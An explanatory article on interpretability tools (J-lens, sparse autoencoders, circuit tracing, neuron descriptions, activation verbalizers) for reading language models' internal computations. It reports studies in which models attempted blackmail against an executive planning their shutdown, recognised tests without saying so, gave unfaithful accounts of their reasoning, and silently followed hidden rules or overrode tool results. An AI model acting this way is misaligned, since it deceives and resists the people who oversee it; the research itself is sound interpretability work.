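A cleaner experiment tested how Claude used the same fact, the language of a passage, in different tasks. The researchers gave Claude eight passages without naming the language, then swapped the direction for the true language with the direction for another. When they swapped Spanish with French on a Spanish passage, Claude said the passage was in French. Asked for a famous author in the language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could detect a French sentence inserted into it.

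### Words that are present but unused, and used but absent

The word "Spanish" appeared in the readouts about equally often in all these tasks, including those where swapping it made no difference. When the model continued the passage, for example, a reader of the list would have seen a correct and relevant word that had no measurable effect on the output.

A model can also use information that isn't on the list. To continue a text with lines of a fixed width, it has to keep track of each line's length in characters. Claude did this well, yet no numbers appeared in the readout, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't change where it broke the line. When Claude was asked how long a line was, numbers did appear in the readout, at 20 positions. It answered 46, and the same swap changed its answer to 65.

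Even when a word on the list affects the output, it may be there because the model needs it to avoid saying that word. Dehaene and Naccache describe an experiment that the Anthropic team ran at their suggestion. The model read a sentence that hinted at France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and had to name either that country or a different one. Removing the "France" direction from the earlier of the layers where the J-space is active hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name a different country.

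### Everyday requests

For the Kyoto question, the lens provides roughly what a curious user would want. "Japan" would probably appear in the list, and swapping it for another concept could test whether it affected the answer. The lens would explain much less if the user asked for a politer version of an email, because fluent wording depends little on the J-space.

Whether a model needs the J-space to recall simple facts is less clear. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, says it doesn't. Multiple-choice results support this, but the fall in trivia scores doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict whether a given task will use the J-space, so a user who saw an uninformative list wouldn't know whether the model had skipped a step or the lens had missed it.

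Summaries depend on the J-space, but a tenant would need more information than the lens provides. A list such as "notice", "tenant" and "months" wouldn't show whether the model had used clause 14 or the usual terms of leases. The tenant could also read the lease itself instead of the lens's output, which would run to 5,000 words for a 500-token answer at ten words per token from a single layer.

The lens doesn't yet provide a warning that an answer may be wrong. Dehaene and Naccache recommend testing whether the J-space encodes the model's confidence and the limits of its knowledge. Their evidence so far is that words such as "damn" and "failure" appeared in the readout when Claude was told not to think about a concept and the concept came up anyway. Those words don't provide a calibrated estimate of whether a date or a dose is correct.

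The lens may be more useful for agents, whose users can't see everything that influences an action. In one test by Gurnee and colleagues, Opus 4.5 searched for recent interpretability research and received fabricated results claiming that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. Its reply didn't mention these results and described invented progress instead. While it processed the results, the top words in the readout included "fake", "injection" and "fraud". These words suggest that the model had classified the results as a prompt injection, text planted to manipulate it. A user who saw them would have good reason to question the reply.

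In another test, Sonnet 4.5 handled a company's emails and could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readout. When the researchers removed the directions for words like these, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, and the share of runs in which it wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71 to 3 percent. Nanda thinks the result probably shows a real effect but warns that removing these directions may also stop the model from writing the words, which could itself change the model's behaviour. If he's right, the experiment doesn't cleanly separate the effect of recognising a test from the effect of writing that it is one.

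### Missing words and unreadable layers

The lens can show a concept only if the concept has a single token. In the email test, it showed "black" where the concept was presumably "blackmail", and in another prompt the closest it came to "photosynthesis" was "phot". It also doesn't show how concepts relate, so a reader who sees "spider", "legs" and "eight" has to guess whether they together mean that a spider has eight legs.

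Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix the first problem with a template lens. They had Claude write passages that lead up to each of about 12,700 common words, then averaged the activations just before the word would appear. With this lens, they could read "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" as whole words. When the model was asked a question about the composer of *Swan Lake*, swapping Tchaikovsky for Beethoven in its activations changed the answer from "Russian" to "German". But the lens sometimes skipped to the final answer, as the tuned lens does, and building it takes a few hundred runs of the model for each word.

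J-lens readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. The authors don't know whether these layers contain nothing that could be put into words or whether the lens fails to read what is there. In the last few layers, the list mainly shows the next token, which the user is about to see anyway. In the layers between, most lists make sense, but the authors haven't measured how many don't.

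The lens is also an approximation. It estimates the effect of a tiny change and assumes that a larger one works in proportion. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) write in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that its average favours what they call coherent features, which are roughly directions along which small changes grow consistently as they pass through the model. A feature with strong but opposite effects in different contexts could largely cancel out in the average, and a reader of the list would miss it.

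The readout can be in a different language from the conversation. When Claude gave the opposite of "small" in Chinese, the English word "big" appeared at intermediate layers. Swapping "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese answer to match. Nanda cautions that English words might rank highly partly because their output rows are larger. Either way, someone who speaks only Chinese might need a translation of the readout.

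### Replications on open models

Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's study of its own models, so outside tests matter. Nanda and two junior researchers built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, from just 25 texts. They report that the core claims held up, but the individual results were uneven:

| Test on Qwen 3.6 27B | Result |
|---|---|
| Unstated steps in another language | Replicated, for both reading and swapping |
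| Prompts containing a typo | Replicated |
| Changing which item the model says it chose | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
| Two-step facts | Swaps had some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better |
| Planned rhymes | Failed |
| Arithmetic | Failed |

The failures in the lower half of the table matter most for reading a model's reasoning. Nanda suspects that the facts in the two-step test were too easy and that pairs such as France and Paris have closely related directions. Swapping the country might then also change the capital, without the model taking a separate step from country to capital. He attributes the other two failures to possible mistakes by his team or to Qwen's weaker abilities. These explanations are plausible, but for now the clearest evidence that the lens reveals intermediate steps comes from Claude.

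The same team found that Qwen's readout can also include whole phrases, because its vocabulary has single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean". These tokens appeared after puns, crossword clues and other ambiguous text. When the researchers pushed activations away from the directions for these tokens, the model recognised puns and wordplay less often. Nanda calls this result preliminary, since pushing activations can also disrupt the model.

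He expects the lens to miss important things and produce many false positives, so he recommends it mainly for generating hypotheses to check with other methods. This makes it more useful to an auditor who has time to investigate a suspicious word than to a user who has to decide whether to trust an answer.

Anyone can try the lens on an open model. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring the insides of models, has a demonstration in which Qwen answers the spider question. *jspace lenses* offers ready-made lenses for five open-weight models, and *JLence* rebuilds the method on a Mac for models with up to 9 billion parameters. Claude's users can't do this for their own conversations because they can't get its activations.

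## Tracing a computation through features and circuits

The J-lens lists words but doesn't show how the model got from one to another. To recover those steps, researchers need units they can name and a way to measure how much each unit contributes to the next. A circuit is a set of connected units that carries out one identifiable computation. For several years, the leading way to find the units was to train a second network on the model's activations. Some researchers now argue that the model's own neurons would have worked as the units.

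### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Its encoder converts the activation h into a list of feature strengths f, and its decoder tries to rebuild h from that list:

f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so most features can be switched off. Each column of the table W_d is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts both tables, and the constants b, to make this loss as small as possible:

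loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, which adds up the squared differences between the activation and its copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, which multiplies the sum of the feature strengths by a number λ that the researchers choose. Without this penalty, the SAE could copy the activation perfectly using hundreds of features with no particular meaning.

An SAE with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and "Japan" (0.6, 0.8) in its dictionary can rebuild the earlier activation (3, 4) from 3 of the first and 4 of the second, or from 5 of "Japan". Both copies are exact, but the strengths add up to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second. With λ = 0.1, the losses are 0.7 and 0.5, so training favours the single feature.

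The penalty also tends to make the SAE understate the strength of its features. If the SAE gives "Japan" a strength of 4.95, the error is 0.0025 and the penalty is 0.495, for a total of 0.4975, which is lower than the 0.5 for an exact copy. Some newer designs limit the number of active features instead of penalizing their strength.

Researchers don't specify in advance which concepts an SAE should find. They label each feature after looking at the passages that activate it most strongly. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer into more than 4,000 features. A human rater scored neurons and features from 0 to 14 on how well they could be explained. The median score was 0 for neurons and 12 for features. A year later, Anthropic extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers amplified a feature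 for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model responded that it was the bridge.

Dictionaries take a lot of compute and memory, though. A dictionary with 131,072 features for a single layer of Llama 3.1 8B would have about 1.07 billion weights, so a set for all 32 layers would be about four times the size of the model.

### From features to a graph

An SAE describes one activation at a time. To connect features across layers, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build a replacement model, a version of the original in which readable features do most of the work of the feed-forward networks:

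1. They train a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles an SAE, but it predicts what the feed-forward networks will add to the residual stream instead of rebuilding its own input. Each feature reads the stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one.
2. They run the original model on one prompt and record everything.
3. They run the prompt again with the transcoder in place of the feed-forward networks. The attention shares and the rescaling come from the recording, so they can't change.
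4. At each layer and token, they add the difference between what the original network produced and what the transcoder predicted.

The added differences, called error terms, make the replacement's output on that prompt identical to the original's. They also contain everything the features do not capture.

The attribution graph shows which units influenced which. Its starting points are the prompt's tokens and the error terms, and its end points are the most probable next tokens. With attention held fixed, only multiplication and addition connect one feature to the next. The edge from feature s to feature t is therefore

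A(s → t) = aₛ × w(s → t),

where aₛ is the strength of s and w is the amount that one unit of s adds to the input of t, over all routes between them. If "Japan" has a strength of 5 and each unit adds 0.6 to the input of a "yen" feature, the edge is 3. A feature's incoming edges and a constant add up to its total input, so a reader can see how much each source contributed.

Even a short prompt activates far too many features to read. To prune the graph, the software estimates how much each feature influences the output, both directly and through other features. If one feature supplies 40 percent of a second feature's input, and the second supplies half of the answer's input, the first supplies 20 percent of the answer's input by that route. The software adds up all the routes for each feature, then keeps just enough of the most influential features to account for a set share of the total influence,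 such as 80 percent. Researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

The graph describes the replacement model, and the original model might work differently. To check, researchers suppress or strengthen a group of features in the original model and see whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts. In O'Reilly's *Emmanuel Ameisen on LLM Interpretability*, Ameisen compares this to studying a mouse by turning a part off to see what stops working. In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. When researchers replaced its features for Texas with features for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

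Because the method holds attention fixed, the graph can show that an attention head moved information about Dallas to the end of the prompt, but not why the head attended to Dallas.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced Claude 3.5 Haiku with a transcoder of 30 million features. One prompt was 36 + 59. The model answered 95, and the graph of its computation showed two parallel paths.

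One path estimated the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 led to a feature for sums of roughly 92. The other path worked out the last digit. A feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" led to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two results determine the answer. Any ten consecutive numbers contain exactly one that ends in 5, so if the estimate narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, the sum must be 95.

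When asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. People learn this method at school, but the graph contains no such step. So the explanation isn't faithful to the model's computation, and the model probably learned to explain addition this way from people's descriptions of how they add.

This false account doesn't harm a user, because the sum is right and a calculator can confirm it. But it would mislead a provider trying to fix arithmetic mistakes into looking for a faulty carrying step that doesn't exist.

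The last-digit feature was also active in text that didn't look like arithmetic, such as a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. The journal began in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, and the model was doing the sum 1959 + 36 = 1995.

### The reach of the method in 2025

The published examples are cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words, according to Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*.

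Each graph also explains just one token, so a 500-token answer would need 500 graphs. At three hours per graph, that is 1,500 hours, or about nine months of full-time work.

The features were incomplete. Ameisen and colleagues tested a replacement model for an 18-layer model without its error terms. The replacement's most probable next token matched the original's on about half of a varied set of prompts. So a clean graph can omit much of what the model did.

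In May 2025 Anthropic released software that draws attribution graphs for open-weight models, and Neuronpedia made it available on its website. The software made graphs quick to draw, but a person still had to interpret them.

### Setbacks for sparse autoencoders

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. They tested whether SAEs were useful for a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They compared SAE features with a linear probe, a small classifier trained directly on the activations. They also tested both on unfamiliar prompts, including jailbreaks, which are written to get around a model's safety training.

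The probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. No single SAE feature could separate the harmful prompts from the harmless ones, even in the training data. A combination of about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on new ones. The team then trained a probe on the SAE's copies of the activations. It did worse than a probe trained on the originals, so the SAE had discarded useful information. Retraining the SAEs on chat data closed about half of the gap. The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority.

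This test covered one task, but *Methodological disaster zone* notes that SAEs also did worse than even simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts. However, both comparisons favour the probe, because the researchers already knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples. An SAE can still find something that nobody thought to look for.

Feature dictionaries generally discard some of the information in a model's activations. Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35 percent of the variation in the activations unexplained. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. When they replaced GPT-4's real activations with ones rebuilt from the dictionary, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with about a tenth of the computing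 power.

Researchers also found that the dictionary they got depended partly on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with the same data and changed only the random starting values. With 131,000 features per dictionary, only about 30 percent were shared across runs. If a feature used to explain an answer appears in one run but not in another, it is hard to call that feature a part of the model.

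The size of the dictionary matters too. Leask and colleagues (2025) trained a second SAE on the directions in an SAE's dictionary and found that it could break a feature for Einstein down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites their work and concludes that such features are underdetermined as mechanisms, meaning that the activations alone don't determine which set of features is right.

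Labels can also be wrong. Astral Codex Ten describes how a feature that researchers took to mean "God" might activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text. Barez and colleagues list other faults, including dead features that never activate, duplicates, and absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. For instance, a feature for words beginning with S may not activate on "short" because a feature for that particular word activates instead. Someone who checked only the general feature would wrongly conclude that the model had not represented the word's first letter.

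High scores on the usual measures don't rule these faults out. SAEs can produce features that look interpretable even from a network with random weights, which has learned nothing.

### Describing every neuron

These problems revived interest in neurons. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) describes what researchers gave up when they moved to learned features. Reading neurons directly requires no second trained network, it refers to parts of the model that researchers can remove to see what they do, and others can repeat it and compare results.

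The obvious objection is that there are too many neurons for people to read. Transluce, a research organisation, addressed this in October 2024 by publishing descriptions of all 458,752 feed-forward neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, explain how language models wrote them:

1. The researchers search a large collection of chats and web pages for the passages on which a neuron is most active.
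2. A language model reads 10 to 20 of these passages, with the active words marked, and suggests a description. It does this 25 times.
3. Another model, the simulator, reads each description and predicts how active the neuron will be on each token of new passages. Twenty of these passages are ones that activate the neuron strongly, and five are random.
4. The description whose predictions correlate best with the neuron's real activity wins.

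For one neuron in the last layer, the suggestion "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while "word fragments 'ab', 'stab', 'LAB'", followed by a few more examples, scored 0.86.

Neurons in this model can have negative or positive values, and the two can correspond to different things. One neuron had its most negative values in passages about Seattle and Portland, and its most positive values in passages mentioning the east. The researchers therefore described each neuron's negative and positive values separately.

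Describing each neuron cost about $0.046, or roughly $21,000 for the whole model. The automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for descriptions by people. They are still incomplete, since a correlation of 0.61 accounts for only about 37 percent of the variation in a neuron's activity. The descriptions are also based only on the strongest activations. Choi and colleagues noticed that neurons with a large effect on an answer were sometimes only moderately active, and the descriptions might not apply then.

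Arora and colleagues at Transluce then used neurons to trace computations, in the 2026 paper that cautioned against dismissing them. They found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether Llama made a verb agree with its subject. For questions about the capital of the state containing a given city, they found small groups of neurons for separate steps, such as identifying the city's state. Changing those neurons changed the answer. This approach doesn't use a transcoder, so it avoids the training and error terms that come with one.

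The researchers still had to choose which tasks to study. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) avoids that choice by recording which of Llama's neurons influenced each prediction across ten million prompts and looking for groups that recur. One group of six neurons handles the choice of "an" instead of "a". The paper measures changes in the model's predictions with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Removing the six neurons produced a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping those six and four that are always active, while removing all the others in the same six layers, produced a divergence of 0.053. If the model had been certain of "an", its probability would have fallen to 0.7 percent in the first case and 95 percent in the second.

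That mechanism is very small, but choosing "an" is also one of the simplest language tasks. Addition seems to need a larger mechanism. According to the same paper, Arora and colleagues identified 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama that implement an addition in base 10.

Since 2025, automation has made labels easy to produce and has let researchers look for circuits without choosing the task beforehand. Language models now also do some of the analysis, such as identifying the neurons relevant to a behaviour. It is less clear how much automation has helped with the last step, working out what a few hundred labelled parts do together.

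### The dispute over whether models are already legible

In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata estimates from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job, another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

One argument is that a neuron often looks incoherent because the observer hasn't found the right description. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi quotes the example of a neuron in a frontier model that responded to "pr", to encoded web addresses and to some Bengali. Decoding the addresses revealed words with "pr", and translating the Bengali also led back to "pr".

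His best-controlled evidence comes from image recognition. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early vision network. When he rebuilt the network with later design improvements but the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Because the size was the same, a shortage of neurons can't fully explain why the original layer was so hard to interpret. This doesn't establish that language models work the same way.

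He speculates that mapping a whole network might be easier than searching it for a single vague concept such as deception, because each neuron that researchers understand narrows down what its neighbours can be doing, as in a crossword.

Recent figures are hard to compare with older ones because both the tools and the standard for calling a neuron interpretable have changed. In 2023 Cammarata's project at OpenAI judged 1.7 percent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model, a figure with a margin of error of about four percentage points. thezvi raises the same objection to comparing the 1.7 percent with the 90 percent for Qwen.

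The result depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata's examples include a neuron for the sense of righteousness when a bargain works better than the expensive alternative. Another responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to voyages and steam engines in general. He admits that the percentage changes depending on how weak activations like these are treated. Neel Nanda thinks the definition is too loose and that several of the examples still mix unrelated meanings. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* quotes him calling the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

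Nanda also rightly objects that even if every neuron's label were correct, we still wouldn't know what a neuron contributes in combination with others. In his deliberately silly example, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one for socks.

The number of neurons at work makes this harder. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), describes the technical paper by Cammarata's colleagues that followed the essay. The paper tested a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its feed-forward blocks for each token. Keeping only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the chosen blocks raised the model's prediction loss by 2.9 percent. That is a small share of the neurons, but at 320 per token, a 500-token answer would require reading 160,000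 labels for a single layer. The earlier estimate of 44 hours of reading assumed that many labels for all 32 layers of Llama combined.

With the same limit on the loss, inneratom-ai tested 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model had to keep on each token fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. The number of neurons it had to keep rose about twentyfold, because the largest model has many more of them. The author is little known, and others have not yet confirmed these measurements. If they are confirmed, larger models may have clearer parts but need more of them to explain each answer.

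Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, test whether neurons are useful for safety work. A Claude agent or a simple search picked neurons in open-weight models using their descriptions, the passages that activated them and their J-lens readouts. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did but, as with SAE features, classifiers trained on labelled examples usually outperformed them.

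The neurons were more useful for other tasks. Steering models with them worked about as well as using trained methods, and they helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in a model through extra training. As with the J-lens, most of these uses would help a provider or an auditor more than an ordinary user.

### Models built to be readable

Another option is to train a model to have simple circuits from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried this in *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, forcing nearly all of a model's weights to zero and leaving as few as one in a thousand nonzero. Each neuron then connects to only a few others, so there are far fewer paths to follow.

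One task was to finish a line of Python code with the right quotation mark. Python accepts single or double quotes around text, but the closing mark must match the opening one. The researchers could follow the whole computation. An early neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another has a positive value for double quotes and a negative one for single quotes. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the mark the model writes. The researchers removed everything except this small circuit and confirmed that it was enough for the task. They also confirmed that the model failed without it.

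On average, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. But a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an ordinary model with the same ability. The researchers also had trouble keeping models readable beyond a few tens of millions of non-zero weights, while Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion weights.

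*Sparse Transformer* (2026) limits the number of active neurons instead of the number of weights. It tests how readable the neurons are by having a language model describe each one from the passages that activate it most, then use the description to guess which of 20 other passages activate it. Half of them do, so random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Across 100 neurons, the guesses were right 86.6 percent of the time, compared with about 61 percent for an ordinary model that predicts text equally well. The neurons responded to things such as loud noises or the moral at the end of a story.

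Companies are unlikely to pay a hundred times as much to run an everyday assistant. The OpenAI team has therefore also tried to connect small readable models to existing ordinary ones, so that a circuit in the readable model could explain a computation in the ordinary one. The team describes these results as preliminary.

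## Translating activations into sentences

For the Kyoto question, the J-lens might list "Japan" and "yen". A sentence such as "the city is in Japan, so the answer is probably the yen" would also show how they are connected. Researchers get such sentences from an activation verbalizer, a language model trained to describe another model's activations or answer questions about them. Anyone can read these sentences, which makes them more comprehensible than word lists and circuits, but false ones can be just as readable as true ones.

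### Putting an activation into a prompt

Researchers can insert an activation from one model into another model's prompt, as though it were a word, and ask a question about it. An early method, Patchscopes, does this with a model that has not been trained to interpret activations.

LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, trains a second model to answer questions about an assistant from the assistant's activations. Researchers record these activations in conversations that include an instruction to the assistant, such as to talk like a pirate. They then insert the activations into the second model's prompt and train it to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" They know the right answers because they know the instructions.

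Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this to a wider range of questions. Their oracle is a copy of the model under study with a small set of additional trained weights. To ask about three activations from layer 18, a researcher gives it a prompt like this:

Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?

The first three question marks are placeholders. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds one activation at each of them:

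h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's residual stream at the placeholder, v is the activation to be read, and ‖ ‖ stands for the length of a vector. The formula rescales v to the length of h, keeping its direction, and adds it to h. If h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 20), the result is (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). The oracle then writes its answer as usual.

The oracles trained on about a million examples. Some were LatentQA conversations, and others were yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a review was positive or a statement was true. In a third task, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the ones whose activations were recorded. This task needs no labels, so any text can supply examples. Training took 10 GPU hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 for a 70-billion-parameter one, which is little compute by the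 standards of the field.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether an oracle could report something that wasn't in the text. They used 20 copies of Google's Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had trained to play a guessing game, in which each copy gave hints about one secret word but never wrote it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method of reading activations. It also did better than earlier activation-reading methods on two other kinds of secret, but on one of the three tasks a method that used only prompts did better than the oracle.

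The oracles could also detect made-up answers from a single activation, which is closer to what most users need. But Karvonen and colleagues found in a small, informal experiment that prompting a model also worked well, so a user who only wants a warning may have little use for an oracle.

### Answers that pass through named concepts

An oracle's answer doesn't show which part of the activation it came from. Huang, Choi and colleagues at Transluce tried to fix this in *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) by splitting the work between two networks. The encoder, which resembles that of a sparse autoencoder, reduces each activation to 16 concepts from a dictionary of 32,768. The decoder is a language model that receives only those concepts and a question. Because the encoder never receives the question, it can't pick concepts to suit a particular answer.

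The two networks learn together from web pages. The researchers cut a passage into three stretches of 16 tokens, and the model under study reads the first two. The encoder compresses the model's activations from the second stretch into concepts, and the decoder predicts the third stretch from those concepts. The researchers then train the decoder further on questions about what the model assumed about a user, such as their job or marital status.

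In one test, the researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B for a large prime number, such as the 9,973rd, and included the answer in the prompt as a "top-secret shortcut". When they asked Llama afterwards whether it had used a shortcut, it tended to invent a clever method of calculation. The decoder mentioned the hint far more often than Llama did. However, the hint was in the user's message, so the decoder could have reported its presence without detecting that Llama had used it. The best-performing version of the decoder also bypassed the 16 concepts, so nobody could trace its answers back to them.

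The concepts are most useful for checking surprising answers. Llama often ranks 9.11 above 9.9. When the researchers asked the decoder what Llama was considering apart from numbers, its answers mentioned dates and times in about 30 percent of cases, but concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90 percent. Earlier work found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the error, which supports the explanation that date concepts contribute to it.

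The evidence is weaker for the decoder's explanation of why Llama refuses harmful requests. In 50 refusals, Llama usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder attributed about half to worries about legal liability. A concept described as "legal or formal contexts" was highly active in 48 of the 50 cases, but that description also covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept might be active on many harmless requests too.

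### Natural language autoencoders

Oracles and concept decoders answer questions, so someone has to know what to ask. They also need training questions with known answers, and nobody has an answer key for a model's reasoning. Anthropic's natural language autoencoder (NLA), published in May 2026, avoids both problems. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build it from two language models, each of which starts as a copy of the model under study:

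- The verbalizer receives one activation in a fixed prompt and writes a description of it in a few short paragraphs.
- The reconstructor receives only this description and tries to rebuild the activation. It keeps the model's layers up to the one that the activation came from.

The idea is that a good description should contain enough information to recover the activation. Training therefore tries to minimise

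L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖²

where h is the activation, z is the description, AR(z) is the reconstructor's attempt, and E is the average over many activations and descriptions. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always outputs h̄ scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. If the average squared distance from activations to h̄ is 0.5, and to their reconstructions is 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

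Training begins with a warm start, because an untrained verbalizer writes nonsense. The researchers cut texts off at random points and record the activation at each cut. Claude Opus 4.5 reads the text and describes what a language model would probably be "thinking about" there. The verbalizer learns to write these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse. This gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. The main stage then repeats three steps:

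1. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of an activation.
2. The reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each one. The software adjusts the reconstructor's weights to reduce its error, which is ordinary regression.
3. Each description earns a reward that is higher the smaller its error. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions like the ones with the highest rewards.

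The verbalizer has to be trained with reinforcement learning because it chooses words, and the training software can't trace errors back through those choices as it can through a calculation. By the end of training, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is between 0.6 and 0.8.

The loss doesn't reward descriptions for being true or readable, so the two networks could develop a private code. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the score rose. The warm start and a penalty on drifting from normal writing seem to prevent this. When the researchers paraphrased the finished verbalizer's descriptions, reordered their points or translated them into French, the FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the text.

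In the warm start, the verbalizer first learns from one model's guesses about what another model might represent internally. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

### A planned rhyme and a rigged calculator

Earlier research found that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on Claude Opus 4.6 with a couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model usually ends the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA's explanation mentioned a rabbit several times.

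To check whether this reflected a plan, they edited the explanation. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and subtracted one result from the other. This gave them a direction Δ, which they added to the model's real activation at the line break:

h(new) = h + α ‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the edit. With a strong enough edit, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and one of the new lines was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". But the edit produced the intended rhyme only about half the time, and some other results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

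The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the edit might just have made "mouse" more likely everywhere. Another experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions contained a scoring rule that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the rule. When the researchers edited the explanation to say that even numbers were penalised, the model gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than after a random change. A test of faithfulness needs this kind of comparison. However, the behaviour is fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public API.

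The second case is closer to everyday use. A user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the tool's result. According to the NLA's explanations, the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on that number. An attribution graph supported this account.

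The explanations also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers think the model registered the mismatch without having planned to deceive anyone. Here the user got the right number. If the tool had been looking up a bank balance, the assistant could have done harm by silently replacing the result with its own figure, and its reply would have looked the same.

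Nobody had to guess the right question in either case. This helped even more when an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations showed the model treating the user as a Russian speaker well before it replied. That led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

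### Tests that a model recognises without mentioning it

Before releasing a model, companies test how it behaves in staged situations. The results may be misleading if the model can tell it is being tested, and its chain of thought doesn't always reveal this. In the blackmail test described earlier, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer and wrote nothing about a test, but an NLA explanation included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

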